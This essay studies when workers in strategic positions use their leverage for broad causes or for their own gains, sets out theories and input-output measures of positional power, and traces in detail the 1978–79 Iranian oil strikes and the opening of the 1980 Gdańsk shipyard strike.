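# Workers in strategic positions: when they use their leverage for broad causes and when for their own gains

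## What makes workers strategic, and what makes a demand broad?

Workers in strategic positions hold jobs that many other people's work depends on, so a small number of them can halt an industry, and sometimes a whole economy or government, by stopping work. Examples include oil workers, power-station operators, dockworkers, miners and air traffic controllers. These groups have used their leverage for very different ends. In Iran in 1978–79, oil workers began by demanding better pay and went on to strike for the end of the Shah's rule. In 1980, workers at the Gdańsk shipyard in communist Poland stayed on strike after management had met their own demands. American air traffic controllers struck in 1981 for better terms for themselves, and lost. The same choice now matters in artificial intelligence, because AI developers and their suppliers still need a fairly small number of researchers,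 engineers and chip-plant staff, who could use their leverage for a wider public or only for themselves.

Comparing these groups requires a way to tell which workers have this kind of leverage and who would benefit from their demands.

### Position, skill and organisation

During the Second World War, the American economist John Dunlop worked as an administrator for the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that handled labour disputes. Part of his job was to keep down wildcat strikes, which workers start without their union's approval, and he saw how much they could disrupt. In 1949 he wrote that unions had succeeded where their members held a strategic position in technology and in the market. He distinguished this from skill, defining "strategic" as "sheer bargaining power by virtue of location and position in the productive process". Moody (2023), in *In Search of Worker Strategy*,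 traces the idea from Dunlop to the present and explains that the distinction matters because Dunlop thought workers with scarce skills might form a union of their own craft and exclude everyone else, whereas workers in key positions may have no special skill.

John Womack, a historian of the Mexican Revolution, took up Dunlop's idea while studying industry in the state of Veracruz. He argues that production is weakest where its parts join, such as at a loading dock, a switchboard or the rail link between two plants, because workers there can stop production on both sides. He is more interested in the engineering of work than in its social relations. French and James (2007) attack this preference at length in *The Travails of Doing Labor History*, partly because he passes so quickly over earlier research on machinery and strategic skills. In a review for the Labor and Working-Class History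 Association (LAWCHA), Harvey Schwartz (2025) reports that Womack holds that workers without the power to disrupt cannot make a realistic strategic plan, and expects little from isolated gig workers or the staff of single Starbucks shops.

Yet Womack also credits office janitors with strategic power, since a large building soon becomes unusable without them. Gabriel Winant, a historian, argues in a review of Womack's book *Labor Power and Strategy* that this stretches the concept to cover nearly everyone, because every employer has some economic reason for every job. He proposes also considering how easily workers can be replaced. Call-centre staff may be numerous, well connected and militant, but an employer can replace them quite easily. That seems right, and it makes "strategic" a matter of degree. A position is more strategic when each striker stops more people's work and when the employer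 needs longer to find a substitute.

The sociologist Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, supplied the terms that most of this literature now uses. Structural power comes from workers' place in the economic system, either because a tight labour market makes any worker hard to replace or because they hold a strategic location in a key industry. Associational power comes from organising collectively in unions, parties, works councils and sometimes community groups. Giovanni Arrighi and Beverly Silver, in a 1984 essay that the German magazine Wildcat carries online, use the name "workplace bargaining power" for the part of structural power that rests on location. One of their examples shows why it needs its own name. In January 1936, during mass unemployment, a small group at a Firestone tyre plant in Akron, Ohio, secretly planned a sit-down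 strike, in which workers stop work but stay inside the plant. Within ten days such strikes had spread to Goodrich and Goodyear. With so many people looking for jobs, these workers' power can hardly have come from a shortage of labour.

The leverage workers get from their position does not steadily weaken as production modernises. Silver (2003) argues in *Forces of Labor* that just-in-time production, in which firms hold few stocks and parts arrive as the line needs them, can make employers more vulnerable to stoppages, including those by transport or communications workers outside the firm.

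Womack accepts that organisation matters, but he puts structural power first and expects organisation to form around it. Several respondents in his book disagree, among them Katy Fox-Hodess, whose research on dockworkers suggests that a strong position gives workers little power where unions in general are weak. Winant adds the case of American concrete drivers at Glacier Northwest, who walked out leaving wet concrete in some of the trucks. They had about as much leverage over a perishable product as anyone could have, but the concrete hardened and the company won a claim against the union in the Supreme Court. Winant also mentions nurses, who cannot directly use their power over life and death because it is so great. They plan their strikes so that the hospital keeps running, and put pressure on it through the cost of temporary staff.

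### Measuring the power to disrupt

The Italian sociologist Luca Perrone proposed measuring workers' "disruptive potential" by their industry's position in the network of economic dependence between industries. He took his data from the input-output tables of Italy's central statistical bureau, which list how much each industry buys from every other.

An invented economy of three sectors shows the principle, though not Perrone's exact index. A steelworks buys 20 euros of power to make 100 euros' worth of steel. A car plant buys 10 euros of power and 30 euros of steel to make 100 euros' worth of cars, which it sells only to households. The power company buys nothing from the steelworks or the car plant.

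| Supplier | Per 100 euros of power | Per 100 euros of steel | Per 100 euros of cars | Direct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Steelworks | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Car plant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Power and steel tie on direct purchases, but the steel in the cars also needed power. Making 30 euros of steel takes 6 euros of power, so 100 euros of cars depend on 16 euros of power in all, and the power company's total rises from 30 to 36. Economists use matrices to do the same sum for many sectors at once. If *A* is the table of direct inputs per euro of output, *A*² gives the inputs at one remove, *A*³ those at two removes, and so on. The whole series, *I* + *A* + *A*² + …, equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹, which is called the Leontief inverse after Wassily Leontief. Here *I* is the identity matrix and stands for the final output itself. In the toy economy the series ends at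 *A*², because no chain is longer than power to steel to cars.

Money values understate the leverage, however. Only 16 euros of power go into 100 euros of cars, but without power the plant makes no cars. Suppose the power company employs 100 people, the steelworks 1,000 and the car plant 5,000, and that nobody holds stocks or has another supplier. A power strike then idles 6,000 other people, or 60 for each striker. A steel strike idles 5,000, or 5 for each striker. A strike at the car plant idles no one further down the chain, although the steelworks would soon lose its orders. If the car plant held two months' supply of steel, a steel strike would idle nobody there for the first two months, but the input-output table would be the same.

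After Perrone died in 1980, Erik Olin Wright edited the work for publication as two articles, *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (Perrone, 1983) and a 1984 article on strikes and wages. According to Moody's summary, workers' positions had some effect on their wages but little on how readily they struck, which was not what Perrone had expected. One possible explanation is that employers in vulnerable industries raise wages when workers threaten to strike, so the strike never happens. This is plausible, but strike counts alone cannot confirm it, because an industry may also have no strikes when its workers are too weak to try. *The positional power of American labor, 1963–1977* (Wallace, Griffin and Rubin, 1989) extended the inquiry to the United States.

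Newer studies mostly look at the labour share, the part of an industry's value added that goes to employees. Samartzidis, Mundt and Schulz (2024), in *Input specificity and labor's bargaining power*, used data on 248 regions in 24 European countries from 2000 to 2010. They found higher labour shares in sectors whose products looked more tailored to particular buyers, and so harder to replace, even after allowing for unionisation and unemployment. The link explains differences between places better than changes over time. They also suspect that bargaining institutions help workers in Western Europe gain more from good positions than workers in the East do, which would mean that the gains from structural power depend on associational power. *Globalization and Income Distribution*, an article in the *British Journal of Industrial Relations*, covers 40 countries and 35 sectors from 1995 to 2009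 and similarly finds higher labour shares in sectors that are more central in the world's input-output network.

The agreement is encouraging, but a little odd because Samartzidis and colleagues treat an input as easier to replace if many sectors use it, whereas a centrality measure will tend to rate such an input highly. Electricity fits their assumption poorly, since nearly everyone uses it and hardly anyone can do without it.

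*The Dependency Structure of Bad Jobs* (2020), which also draws on American input-output tables, finds lower wages and benefits in industries that depend on powerful buyers. It attributes this to those industries having less surplus to share. By the same reasoning, workers in a central industry may earn more because their employer makes more money, whether or not anyone fears a strike. The tables also group workers by industry, so a power company's accountants appear in the same row as its control-room staff. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a paper for a sociology conference in August 2026, therefore combines input-output tables with employment data to trace how a disruption in one occupation would spread to others.

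All of these studies deal with pay, strikes or shares of income, and none shows what workers with leverage ask for when they use it.

### Who gains from a demand

A sectional demand benefits only or mainly the workers who make it. A broad demand is intended to benefit mainly people outside that group, who may include coworkers at the same company. Moody cites the historian Nelson Lichtenstein on the wildcat strikes at General Motors after the United Auto Workers won recognition there in 1937. Well-placed workers gained at once, but a strike in one department could mean a layoff in the next.

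Suppose the 400 people who run a country's electricity control rooms strike with a mixed list of six demands. Real lists are often mixed in the same way.

| Demand | Who would gain | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A 12 per cent rise for control-room staff | The 400 | Sectional |
| The return of a dismissed colleague | One of the 400 | Sectional |
| A second operator on every night shift | The 400, through easier nights; all users, through fewer failures | Unclear without more evidence |
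| A higher minimum pension for everyone | Millions of pensioners | Broad |
| The right of every employee to join an independent union | All employees, the 400 among them | Broad |
| An end to power exports to a neighbouring state at war | The people whom that state is attacking | Broad |

Demands about safety and staffing, like the one for a second operator, are the hardest to classify because the same measure helps the strikers and the public. One test is whether the strikers would accept an automatic backup that prevented as many failures but left their nights as hard as before. The demand is broad if they would accept it, and looks sectional if they would refuse, even if their leaflet cites public safety.

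The list has three broad demands, two sectional ones and one that is in doubt. I would put very little weight on that count, since strikers can add a demand to a list without giving anything up. Their behaviour when they must choose between demands is better evidence. The government might offer a separate settlement that grants the pay rise and gives the colleague his job back, provided that the operators drop the rest. If they accept, the broad demands were for show or for bargaining. If they stay out and lose more wages, they are giving up pay for other people's claims, although they may also distrust the offer.

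Whether a demand is broad also depends on who counts as the group, and the sensible choice is the people who stop work. A rise for every employee in the electricity industry is a broad demand if only the 400 operators strike for it, but a sectional one if the whole industry walks out. By this test, a solidarity strike in support of other workers' claims is broad even when those claims are only about pay. An uncomfortable consequence is that a general strike for higher wages is sectional, although half the country might gain from it.

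Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish what workers demand from why they demand it, whether the public supports it, and what results. The pension demand is broad because of who would receive the money. The operators' motives could be concern for their parents, concern for their own retirement, or a wish for friendly crowds at the gates when the police arrive. Mancur Olson's argument that narrow groups can gain while others bear most of the cost concerns motives of this kind, and does not establish what any particular group will demand. The public may resent the tax that pays for the pensions, and many people may be even angrier about the ban on power exports. Many people will also support a sectional demand if they think the workers are underpaid.

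A strike's results are separate from its demands, because a government can grant a higher pension and then let inflation erode its value. Silver counts the new labour movements of countries such as Brazil, South Africa and South Korea among the main forces behind the spread of democracy in the late twentieth century. That is a claim about results. Some of those strikers may have demanded democracy, while others may have struck over wages and weakened a government that other people then brought down.

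### Three famous strikes

The Iranian, Polish and American strikes are useful to compare because they happened within about three years of each other and the strikers in each faced the state as their employer. They differ in their demands and outcomes, and the strikers' positions differ more than the word "strategic" suggests. In the toy economy, a shipyard would sit next to the car plant at the end of the chain, where little else stops for want of a new ship. If the Gdańsk workers could shake a government, their power must have come largely from outside the input-output table. In the case of Iranian oil, a table of sales between industries leaves out the treasury, which depended heavily on oil exports.

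Three cases of this kind cannot establish a rule. Suppose four yes-or-no conditions might matter: whether the strikers had a strong organisation, whether other people were already protesting, whether the government could replace the strikers, and whether the country held free elections. These give sixteen combinations, and three strikes can cover at most three of them. Iran, Poland and the United States also differed in many other ways, any of which might explain the outcome.

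The fame of some strikes also makes it hard to judge how often strategic workers use their leverage for broad causes. Suppose such workers held 100 strikes, 90 over their own pay and 10 for a broad cause. If history books cover half of the broad strikes but only 3 of the pay strikes, a reader will find eight cases, five of them broad, and conclude that these workers usually fight for others, when only one strike in ten was for a broad cause. These figures are invented, but the real error probably runs in the same direction, because history books are more likely to cover a strike that helped topple a regime than a quick pay settlement at a power station.

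A single well-documented case can still show that leverage does not always make workers selfish, if a strategic group turned down a good offer for itself and went on striking for others. Finding out how often leverage does make workers selfish, and under what conditions, also requires less famous cases. Dockworkers, miners and power workers are useful for this because they have struck many times, in many countries, while holding roughly the same position in the economy.

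## How did Iranian oil workers move from pay claims to ending the Shah's rule?

In September 1978, most of the Iranian oil workers who went on strike wanted higher pay and cheaper housing. By the end of October, their representatives were turning down pay offers because the government would not also lift martial law and free political prisoners. The strikers lost in November, struck again from December, and helped to end the monarchy in February 1979. In *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (2018), the historian Peyman Jafari reconstructs the autumn strikes from secret police files, newspapers, leaflets, memoirs and his interviews with 20 oil workers. Most of the people he quotes were active strikers, so his account covers those who stayed at work or joined reluctantly in less detail.

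### Pay and housing

Politicians, writers, students and lawyers began the protests against the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, in 1977. Mass demonstrations followed in January 1978, after a newspaper defamed the exiled cleric Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini. On 19 August arsonists set fire to the Cinema Rex in Abadan, the southern city with the world's largest refinery, and killed more than 400 people. Much of the evidence points to Islamist activists, but the public blamed SAVAK, the Shah's secret police.

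Oil workers also had complaints of their own. They earned more than most Iranian workers, but blue-collar terms were much worse than white-collar ones, and contract workers lacked the job security and benefits of regular staff. Rents had risen steeply, and urban households whose earner worked in production or transport went from spending 19 per cent of their budget on housing in 1971 to nearly 30 per cent in 1976. SAVAK kept watch inside the industry and controlled its unions.

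In March 1978 about 100 employees of a subcontractor at the Tehran refinery struck over an unpaid New Year bonus, and went back the same day when officials promised to deal with it. In July the refinery's own workers, through a secret strike committee of seven, gave the National Iranian Oil Company (NIOC) two months to solve their housing problems. They asked above all for an allowance to cover rents that they said had quadrupled within a year. When the deadline passed on 8 September, about 200 workers and their families put up tents in front of the refinery. By coincidence, soldiers killed 79 demonstrators in Tehran's Zhaleh Square that same day, which became known as Black Friday. Several of the refinery workers later said the killings had helped to set off their strike. Soldiers with two tanks came to clear the tents late on 9 September, and the next morning 500 of the refinery's 1,500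 employees, all blue-collar workers, stopped work. The refinery went on producing because the white-collar staff kept the control rooms running.

The strikes reached the southern oil province of Khuzestan in the third week of September. Some employees of a contractor at the Abadan refinery struck over unpaid August wages. The refinery's cleaners wanted a pay rise and the right to company houses. In Ahwaz, the centre of the southern oilfields, several hundred office staff stopped work at OSCO, the company that operated the fields under an agreement with NIOC. SAVAK believed the office staff had seen a steel company's subcontractors win a pay rise and wanted one too.

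SAVAK counted 21 oil strikes with about 11,000 strikers between 17 and 26 September. Nearly half of the strikers were in one stoppage in Ahwaz, and many of the others worked for drilling or transport contractors, often in groups of 200 or fewer. Another estimate is that 30,000 oil workers were on strike by 24 September, so the true number is quite uncertain. The demands are clearer. According to the American embassy, the blue-collar workers in the oilfields had 48 demands, the first of which was a 50 per cent wage rise.

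No independent union could have called these strikes. Jafari finds that a handful of militants started almost every one, and that they knew each other through work, prison or politics. Heshmat Re'isi, who had come out of prison in early 1977, got a job at the industry's training centre in Aghajari. Every three months he met about 30 trainees who then returned to different wells, so he had contacts at around 30 wells. When the authorities banished his brother to Kharg Island, the main export terminal, his brother made contacts there too.

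### What concessions did

Most strikes in September and early October ended as soon as NIOC offered something. A stoppage in the central workshop at Abadan lasted two days, until NIOC raised the housing allowance and the workplace bonus and doubled the daily food allowance from 50 to 100 rials. White-collar employees in the same city called off a strike on 9 October after NIOC raised their maximum mortgage from 4 million to 5 million rials. NIOC had a seven-person committee to deal with such claims. It was making separate settlements, and until then nearly everyone accepted them.

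The new housing allowances also show why the extra money won the company little goodwill. It was paying everyone more but preserving the inequality that many blue-collar workers resented. A married blue-collar worker with no company house or mortgage would get 9,000 rials a month, while a married white-collar employee in the same situation would get between 10,000 and 26,000.

The government meanwhile raised the salaries of 900,000 civil servants by 25 per cent, at a cost of 1.5 billion dollars a year. On 5 October more than 50,000 government employees walked out for better pay. Abadan's petrochemical workers and tanker drivers followed a day later, and workers at the Shiraz refinery on 15 October. Jafari concludes that the concessions prompted more strikes instead of preventing them. This is likely, since anyone could see that strikers were winning raises. But the order of events doesn't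 prove it, because inflation and the wider unrest gave people reasons to strike anyway. Jafari also writes that the first wave of oil strikes faded in the first half of October because of the concessions. The concessions probably had both effects, ending one group's strike while encouraging another group to start.

### Soldiers, teachers and petrol queues

The character of the strikes changed at the Abadan refinery. On 7 October, young white-collar employees in its stores department held a two-hour sit-in for higher pay, company houses and a new grading system, and gave management a week to respond. Management did not respond, and on 14 October about 80 of the employees gathered outside the depots. Within an hour, soldiers and SAVAK officers arrived and arrested eight of them.

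This gave the refinery workers a grievance that the company could not settle with allowances. The central workshop struck on 16 October, and other departments soon joined. At one gathering, a spokesman complained that an employee with thirty years' service could not take a match into the refinery, while soldiers walked in with rifles. The head of the refinery offered to accept 18 of the workers' 74 demands, but the strikers said they would stay out until the humiliation ended. By 18 October they had reduced their demands to five. Three concerned pay and rations, and the other two were the dismissal of the general in charge of refinery security and the prosecution of the soldiers who had mistreated workers.

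Those last two demands were political, because they challenged the army under martial law. But they were not broad, because the strikers were the ones the soldiers had mistreated. Young white-collar militants at Abadan were already calling for an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners, while many older workers wanted to keep to economic claims. One white-collar striker told the newspaper *Ettela'at* that the strike had no political aim. He may have meant it, but it was also prudent to say so to a reporter that week.

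In Ahwaz, by contrast, OSCO's white-collar staff went on strike on 18 October mainly to support the teachers, who were already on strike. Two days later, in front of the company's headquarters, engineers and senior employees declared their solidarity with teachers, professors and students. When striking teachers came to one of the gatherings there, the oil workers cheered them. About 30 representatives from Ahwaz, Aghajari, Gachsaran and other oil towns met regularly, so demands could spread quickly between towns. According to Jafari, the Ahwaz staff played a central part in connecting oil workers to other strikers and in putting forward political demands.

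On 21 October workers at the oil depot in Rey, just outside Tehran, stopped work for a few hours. The authorities accepted their demands, and the radio announced at 8.42 that evening that deliveries would go ahead. But drivers had already rushed to the petrol stations, and the chaos lasted until midnight. *Ettela'at* put it on the front page the next day. The strike was small, but it showed oil workers across the country how quickly a stoppage could disrupt the capital. In *Reasons to Revolt*, Jafari (2014) argues that the strikers knew they could disrupt the country's economic and political routine, and cites Perrone's work on positional power.

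### The offers they refused

The government sent Houshang Ansari, the head of NIOC, to Abadan on 22 October. The strikers suspended their strike and elected nine representatives, who reported back to them each day. Ansari sometimes walked out and threatened to call in the army. In the end the management promised a 12.5 per cent rise, rations for white-collar families, and a payment of 7,500 rials, more than the 7,300 the strikers had asked for. But it would not dismiss the general or punish the soldiers.

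The blue-collar workers of the workshop and maintenance departments went back on strike on 28 October. One of the leaders told Jafari that he and others wanted a revolutionary movement, so they had put the offer to the workers hoping that they would reject it. A new list of 27 demands soon circulated. It began with the end of martial law throughout Iran and the release of all political prisoners, and also included the teachers' demands and punishment for the Cinema Rex arson. Nineteen consecutive items covered matters such as pensions, holidays, transport for workers' children and a 70 per cent rise in basic pay. The last was the right to genuine labour unions.

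White-collar staff in Ahwaz had formed an Association of Oil Industry Staff Employees, with one representative for every 50 people in an office. They voted openly, signing their names next to a candidate's on a list on the wall. In the last week of October the association gave Ansari eleven demands, grouped here by who stood to gain.

| Demands of the Ahwaz staff | Who would gain | Class |
|---|---|---|
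| End martial law; free all political prisoners; punish corrupt officials; support the production workers' demands, including the dissolution of SAVAK | Mainly the population at large, with some gains for production workers | Broad |
| Full support for the striking teachers | Teachers | Broad |
| Put Iranians in charge of the industry; send all foreign employees home; use Persian for all communications | Iranian staff, through promotion; the many Iranians who wanted national control of oil | Unclear |
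| End discrimination against women in the industry; reduce manning schedules for offshore crews | Oil workers | Sectional |
| Carry out a new law on housing for workers and staff | Employees whom the law covered | Unclear |

The demands about foreigners show how hard it is to separate motives. Foreign managers and technicians held senior posts that Iranian engineers wanted, earned higher salaries and pushed up local rents. They also reminded many Iranians of the 1953 coup, which removed the prime minister who had nationalised the oil industry. Someone who chanted for them to leave could have had all of this in mind.

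Ansari replied that he could consider the economic demands but not the political ones. The 60 representatives told him the political demands were their main concern and turned down what amounted to a separate settlement, so the talks broke down.

This should not be given too much weight, for two reasons. The representatives refused, and nobody can tell how all the staff would have voted in a secret ballot. Many strikers also lost little pay. Iranian law allowed an employer to lay off a worker after six days of unexcused absence, so some strikers turned up on the fifth day and then left again. In November, reporters found refinery workers who came in for each shift but did little, and who still drew their pay and lived in company houses. The authorities in Ahwaz did evict some white-collar strikers and cut some salaries, but for most strikers the main risk was being imprisoned or shot.

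### Whose oil to stop

The operators in the control rooms and production units had the most leverage in a refinery, and they were the last to use it. At Abadan they joined the strike on 29 October, nearly two weeks after the workshop workers, and halted most of production. A refinery works continuously, so a sudden stop can wreck equipment and a safe shutdown takes a long time. This made the operators' leverage dangerous to use, like that of the nurses Winant describes. Jafari adds that the operators were less willing to strike because they were few and felt responsible for the whole plant.

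Others were less patient. A white-collar supervisor went to Cheshmeh Khosh, in the north of Khuzestan, to persuade blue-collar workers to stop production. A foreman objected that white-collar staff had never supported the earlier strikes. The supervisor and a few colleagues then closed a valve on the pipeline that carried oil from that site and two others to Ahwaz. This is a very clear example of a strategic position, but it also meant that a few men decided for three groups of workers, at least one of which had just refused.

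On 30 October the representatives in Ahwaz announced that production and export had stopped completely. That was an exaggeration, as output in early November was still a little over 1 million barrels a day, down from more than 6 million. About 37,000 oil workers were on strike in the south, some thirty tankers were waiting at Kharg Island, and only four of its fourteen loading berths were open. The oil workers also demanded an end to exports to Israel, which bought about 60 per cent of its oil from Iran, and to South Africa, which bought about 90 per cent.

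At the same meeting the representatives decided to keep producing 350,000 barrels a day for use inside Iran. They wanted to keep the public on their side, and their own families needed fuel too. One striker told a journalist that he would kill anyone who stopped him from getting heating oil to his old mother in Isfahan. Because Iran exported most of its oil, the workers could cut the government's revenue while still supplying homes and petrol stations. Few strategic groups can hurt a government with so little harm to the public, and even in this strike Abadan itself ran short of petrol.

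### The split of 4 November

The army occupied the main oil installations on 31 October. Soldiers entered the Abadan refinery the next day, and their commander asked the strikers to give him until 4 November to see to their demands.

On that day, the strikers were arguing over their demands. They had already come close to blows on 29 October over placards calling for an end to martial law, and had taken the placards down to preserve unity. Now a majority agreed to concentrate on economic issues. Many of the older workers, including supporters of the Tudeh, Iran's pro-Soviet communist party, shouted for bread, housing and liberty. A younger man who supported Khomeini climbed a scaffold and told the crowd that inflation would melt any pay gains like snow in the sun. He was appealing to self-interest as much as sacrifice, since a pay rise would be worth little if the government that granted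 it stayed in power.

That evening about a thousand people prepared to spend the night in the refinery's administrative buildings, but troops drove them out towards midnight. Paul Balta of *Le Monde* reported that eleven people were wounded and two of them died, but Jafari found no other account of the deaths. The authorities arrested about 160 oil workers and 60 other people overnight and the next morning. On 5 November a member of the strike committee held up a bloodied shirt before the workers and argued that political demands must now come first. The committee then issued nine demands, which included abolishing SAVAK, releasing political prisoners and prosecuting those responsible for recent killings.

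A majority favoured economic demands one day and political ones the next, after a violent raid. The raid surely mattered, and so did film of soldiers attacking students in Tehran, but the strike committee had also changed. The radicals had chosen six of its 13 members to continue on 4 November and dropped the others for being too friendly with the authorities. The committee that put politics first was therefore a different body from the one that had led the strike a few days earlier. Its argument predated the violence, which made it easier to win.

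### Defeat in November

The Shah appointed a military government on 6 November. He said in a broadcast that he had heard the message of the nation's revolution, and complained that strikers had stopped the oil the country's life depended on. Two days later the military commander at Abadan promised to meet the workers' economic demands, and the authorities offered to raise wages by a further 10 per cent. The strikers refused. One recalled that the authorities accepted whatever they asked for, "but we came with another excuse".

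The government had more success with force. On 12 November troops entered the refinery with batons and bayonets. Soldiers arrested workers at home and marched others back to their jobs. The operators returned on 14 November, although many workers in other departments came in but worked slowly. In the following weeks the government arrested around 200 strike leaders across the industry. By 19 November about 80 per cent of the southern oil workers were back, after a 22 per cent pay rise and the acceptance of most of their economic demands. Five days later output had nearly returned to normal.

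The strikers who had turned down money on 8 November accepted it ten days later, when the alternative was prison. Because the pay rise and the military force arrived together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to ending the strike. Accounts that cite the October refusals as proof of the workers' commitment should also mention how the strike ended.

The strikers were difficult to replace. The navy sent in technicians who did not know the equipment, or even which way the oil was supposed to flow through the pipes, and they caused an estimated $3 million of damage at Aghajari. But the strikers had no national body to coordinate the fields, refineries and terminals, and although they had declared their support for teachers and students, they had no permanent links with other strikers. Fox-Hodess's point about dockworkers applies here, because the strikers' strong position did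 not make up for their weak associational power.

The Tehran refinery took longer to join the strike. On 6 November its blue-collar workers marched to the canteen to ask the white-collar staff to join them. The organisers had arranged for a few sympathisers to stand up with flowers and shout the same slogan of unity, and the rest followed. The two groups elected a joint strike committee of twelve. If the march failed, the organisers planned to blow up pipelines and pumping stations with help from the Fada'iyan, a Marxist guerrilla group.

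### One will, or many grievances?

The French philosopher Michel Foucault visited Abadan in November 1978 and talked to refinery workers. He compared them to Iran Air pilots, who could hardly complain about their salaries, and reported that they wanted an end to martial law, freedom for political prisoners, and punishment for thieves and torturers. Some told him they also wanted SAVAK dissolved. He saw "a perfect collective will" in the revolution and thought a political spirituality moved people to act.

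Foucault reported the demands accurately, and his list is close to the nine that the Abadan committee issued on 5 November. But he arrived when political demands were at their height, and a visitor in September would have heard about rents and overtime meals. In comparing the oil workers with the pilots, he also overlooks differences within the oil industry. Some strikers were unskilled workers on the minimum wage, or contract staff still waiting for their August wages.

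The strikers argued over slogans, placards, negotiators and whether to stop production, so they did not act with a single will. Some used threats. At Abadan, a young Islamist drove some friends to a stop where they planned to throw a petrol bomb at the bus that took workers to the night shift. The man who was to throw it lost his nerve, and the group later threw stones at the bus instead. In Gachsaran, another Islamist and his colleagues agreed to bomb the houses of persistent strike-breakers and to kill any whose work was crucial to production.

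Jafari argues that oil workers joined the revolution because of grievances over what they had experienced at work and at home, and that other accounts overlook this when they credit only Khomeini's followers or communist agitators. The demands of September support him, as does the fact that pay and housing were still on the lists in October. But grievances alone don't explain why the workers' demands changed within about six weeks, since workers had complained about wages, housing and SAVAK throughout the 1970s.

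He accepts this and treats grievances only as a starting point. He argues that workers came to interpret them differently through contact with the revolutionary movement. One man told him, "Suddenly I wasn't anymore just an employee". The man began to think about his father's hardship and his brother, who had a diploma but no job. This argument is convincing, although "contact with the movement" is so broad that it would be hard to disprove. The more specific claims are easier to check against the dates. The Abadan workers' quarrel with the army began when soldiers entered the refinery, and the Ahwaz staff struck in support of the teachers once the teachers were on strike.

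The accounts that credit agitators deserve a little more weight than he gives them. His own chapters describe many people who had planned for months and did not want the strikes to end when the company met the demands. Secret police officers tend to see agitators everywhere, and old militants may exaggerate their own part, but here their accounts agree. Age also mattered. On 12 November the American embassy reported that nearly all the OSCO staff with less than five years' service were still on strike, while nearly all the senior staff were working. Most likely, young militants with political aims already existed, ordinary grievances gave them a following, and the army's conduct enlarged it.

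### How Khomeini's allies took over the strike

The organisers began planning another strike as soon as the November one collapsed. It started in December and was better organised. By 23 December a body calling itself the United Syndicate of the Workers of the Iranian Oil Industry had issued a communiqué. Exports had stopped by the end of the month. Fuel for home use also ran short, and the prime minister's office wrote a report on the shortage on 16 December.

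This gave people outside the industry an opening. On 29 December Khomeini, then living near Paris, appointed a committee under Mehdi Bazargan to go to the oilfields and make sure workers produced enough oil for domestic needs and none for export. Bazargan led the Freedom Movement of Iran, a party of religious liberals. The strikers' own representatives had adopted the same policy in Ahwaz two months earlier, but now politicians decided how much oil would flow and could claim the credit for keeping people warm.

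In the autumn the strike committees had included both leftists and followers of Khomeini, with the left dominant. When an Islamist organiser in Ahwaz was away, he trusted a leftist engineer, Javad Khatami, with the strike money. According to Jafari, controlling the strikes in January gave the leaders of the Freedom Movement a formidable advantage in shaping the industry after the revolution. These leaders soon formed the core of the Provisional Government.

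The Shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, and an insurrection on 10 and 11 February overthrew what remained of his government. Jafari calls the oil workers' part pivotal, since the Shah had survived months of mass demonstrations before the oil strikes paralysed the state. The strikes certainly did great damage, but the strikers' return to work in November did not save him. By December, so many civil servants and other workers were also on strike that nobody can isolate the effect of the oil strikes.

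### The councils and what came after

After the insurrection, oil workers set up councils, or *showras*, through which they claimed a say in running the industry. Councils in other industries often struggled because their members lacked technical and administrative knowledge and had to rely on managers, who gradually recovered control. The oil councils had more of this knowledge because many left-wing white-collar employees who had been active in the strikes joined them.

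The oil councils' greatest problem was the Provisional Government, which imposed its own managers. The left was divided and had no clear plan for the councils. Khomeini's supporters worked inside the councils against both the left and the Provisional Government. Many ordinary oil workers supported both the councils and the new Islamic Republic. By late 1981, Khomeini's camp had monopolised state power and suppressed its rivals. Jafari attributes the end of the oil councils to this repression and to the war with Iraq, which began in September 1980. The war gave the state a justification for silencing workers and destroyed the places where the oil workers' movement had been strongest.

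The revolution met several of the strikers' demands by ending the Shah's martial law, freeing his political prisoners and dissolving SAVAK. It did not give them the independent unions they had requested at Abadan, and the new government soon began jailing its own opponents. The workers had stopped oil production, but by January others were already deciding when it should resume.

Contract workers have led the largest oil strikes of recent years. In June 2021 they stopped work at refineries, petrochemical plants and construction sites in many parts of the country. They demanded higher wages, ten days off after every twenty days of work, and an end to hiring through labour contractors, which left them without the job security of permanent staff. In October 2022, during the protests over Mahsa Amini's death in police custody, some contract workers at Asaluyeh, on the Gulf coast, also chanted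 against the country's leadership, but their strike did not grow to anything near the scale of the 1978 stoppage. In June 2024 contract workers began another large campaign, again demanding better pay and the removal of the contractors, and this time fourteen days off after every fourteen worked.

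## Why did the Gdańsk shipyard strike continue after its own claims were met?

On Saturday 16 August 1980, management at the Gdańsk shipyard agreed to a pay rise and most of the workers' other demands. The strike committee called off the strike, and nearly everyone went home. A few hundred people stayed in the yard and began a new strike in support of strikers elsewhere in the city. Most of the other shipyard workers joined them when they came back on Monday. Two weeks later the government accepted trade unions independent of the Communist Party, which no other state in the Soviet bloc had done.

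### A dismissal and a pay claim

The Polish government raised meat prices on 1 July 1980, and strikes began the same day. More than 80,000 people in nearly 180 places went on strike that month, according to an essay by the historian Grzegorz Majchrzak in the booklet of Madaj's *Strike!*, a board game about the shipyard. The authorities settled with them one workplace at a time. Sometimes they offered a pay rise only to the department that had stopped work, and the other departments then went on strike too.

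On 7 August the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk dismissed Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator who had worked there since 1950 and was five months from retirement. She belonged to the Free Trade Unions of the Coast, a small unofficial group. The European Solidarity Centre, a museum and archive in Gdańsk, describes the dismissal as punishment for her work with the group. Bogdan Borusewicz, a history graduate in the same group, planned a strike to defend her. Three young shipyard workers, Jerzy Borowczak, Ludwik Prądzyński and Bogdan Felski, started it on the morning of 14 August.

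The organisers doubted that sympathy for one colleague would persuade a yard of up to 18,000 people to strike. *Spring in Summer* (Harris, 2015), a day-by-day history of the strikes, quotes Borowczak as saying that the dismissal "wasn't something that directly affected people". They therefore also used their posters to demand a rise of 1,000 złoty a month. Felski suggested the sum because he thought he would be left standing alone with his placard if they asked for less. Borowczak told his department that two larger departments had already stopped work, without knowing whether this was true, and about thirty people followed him out.

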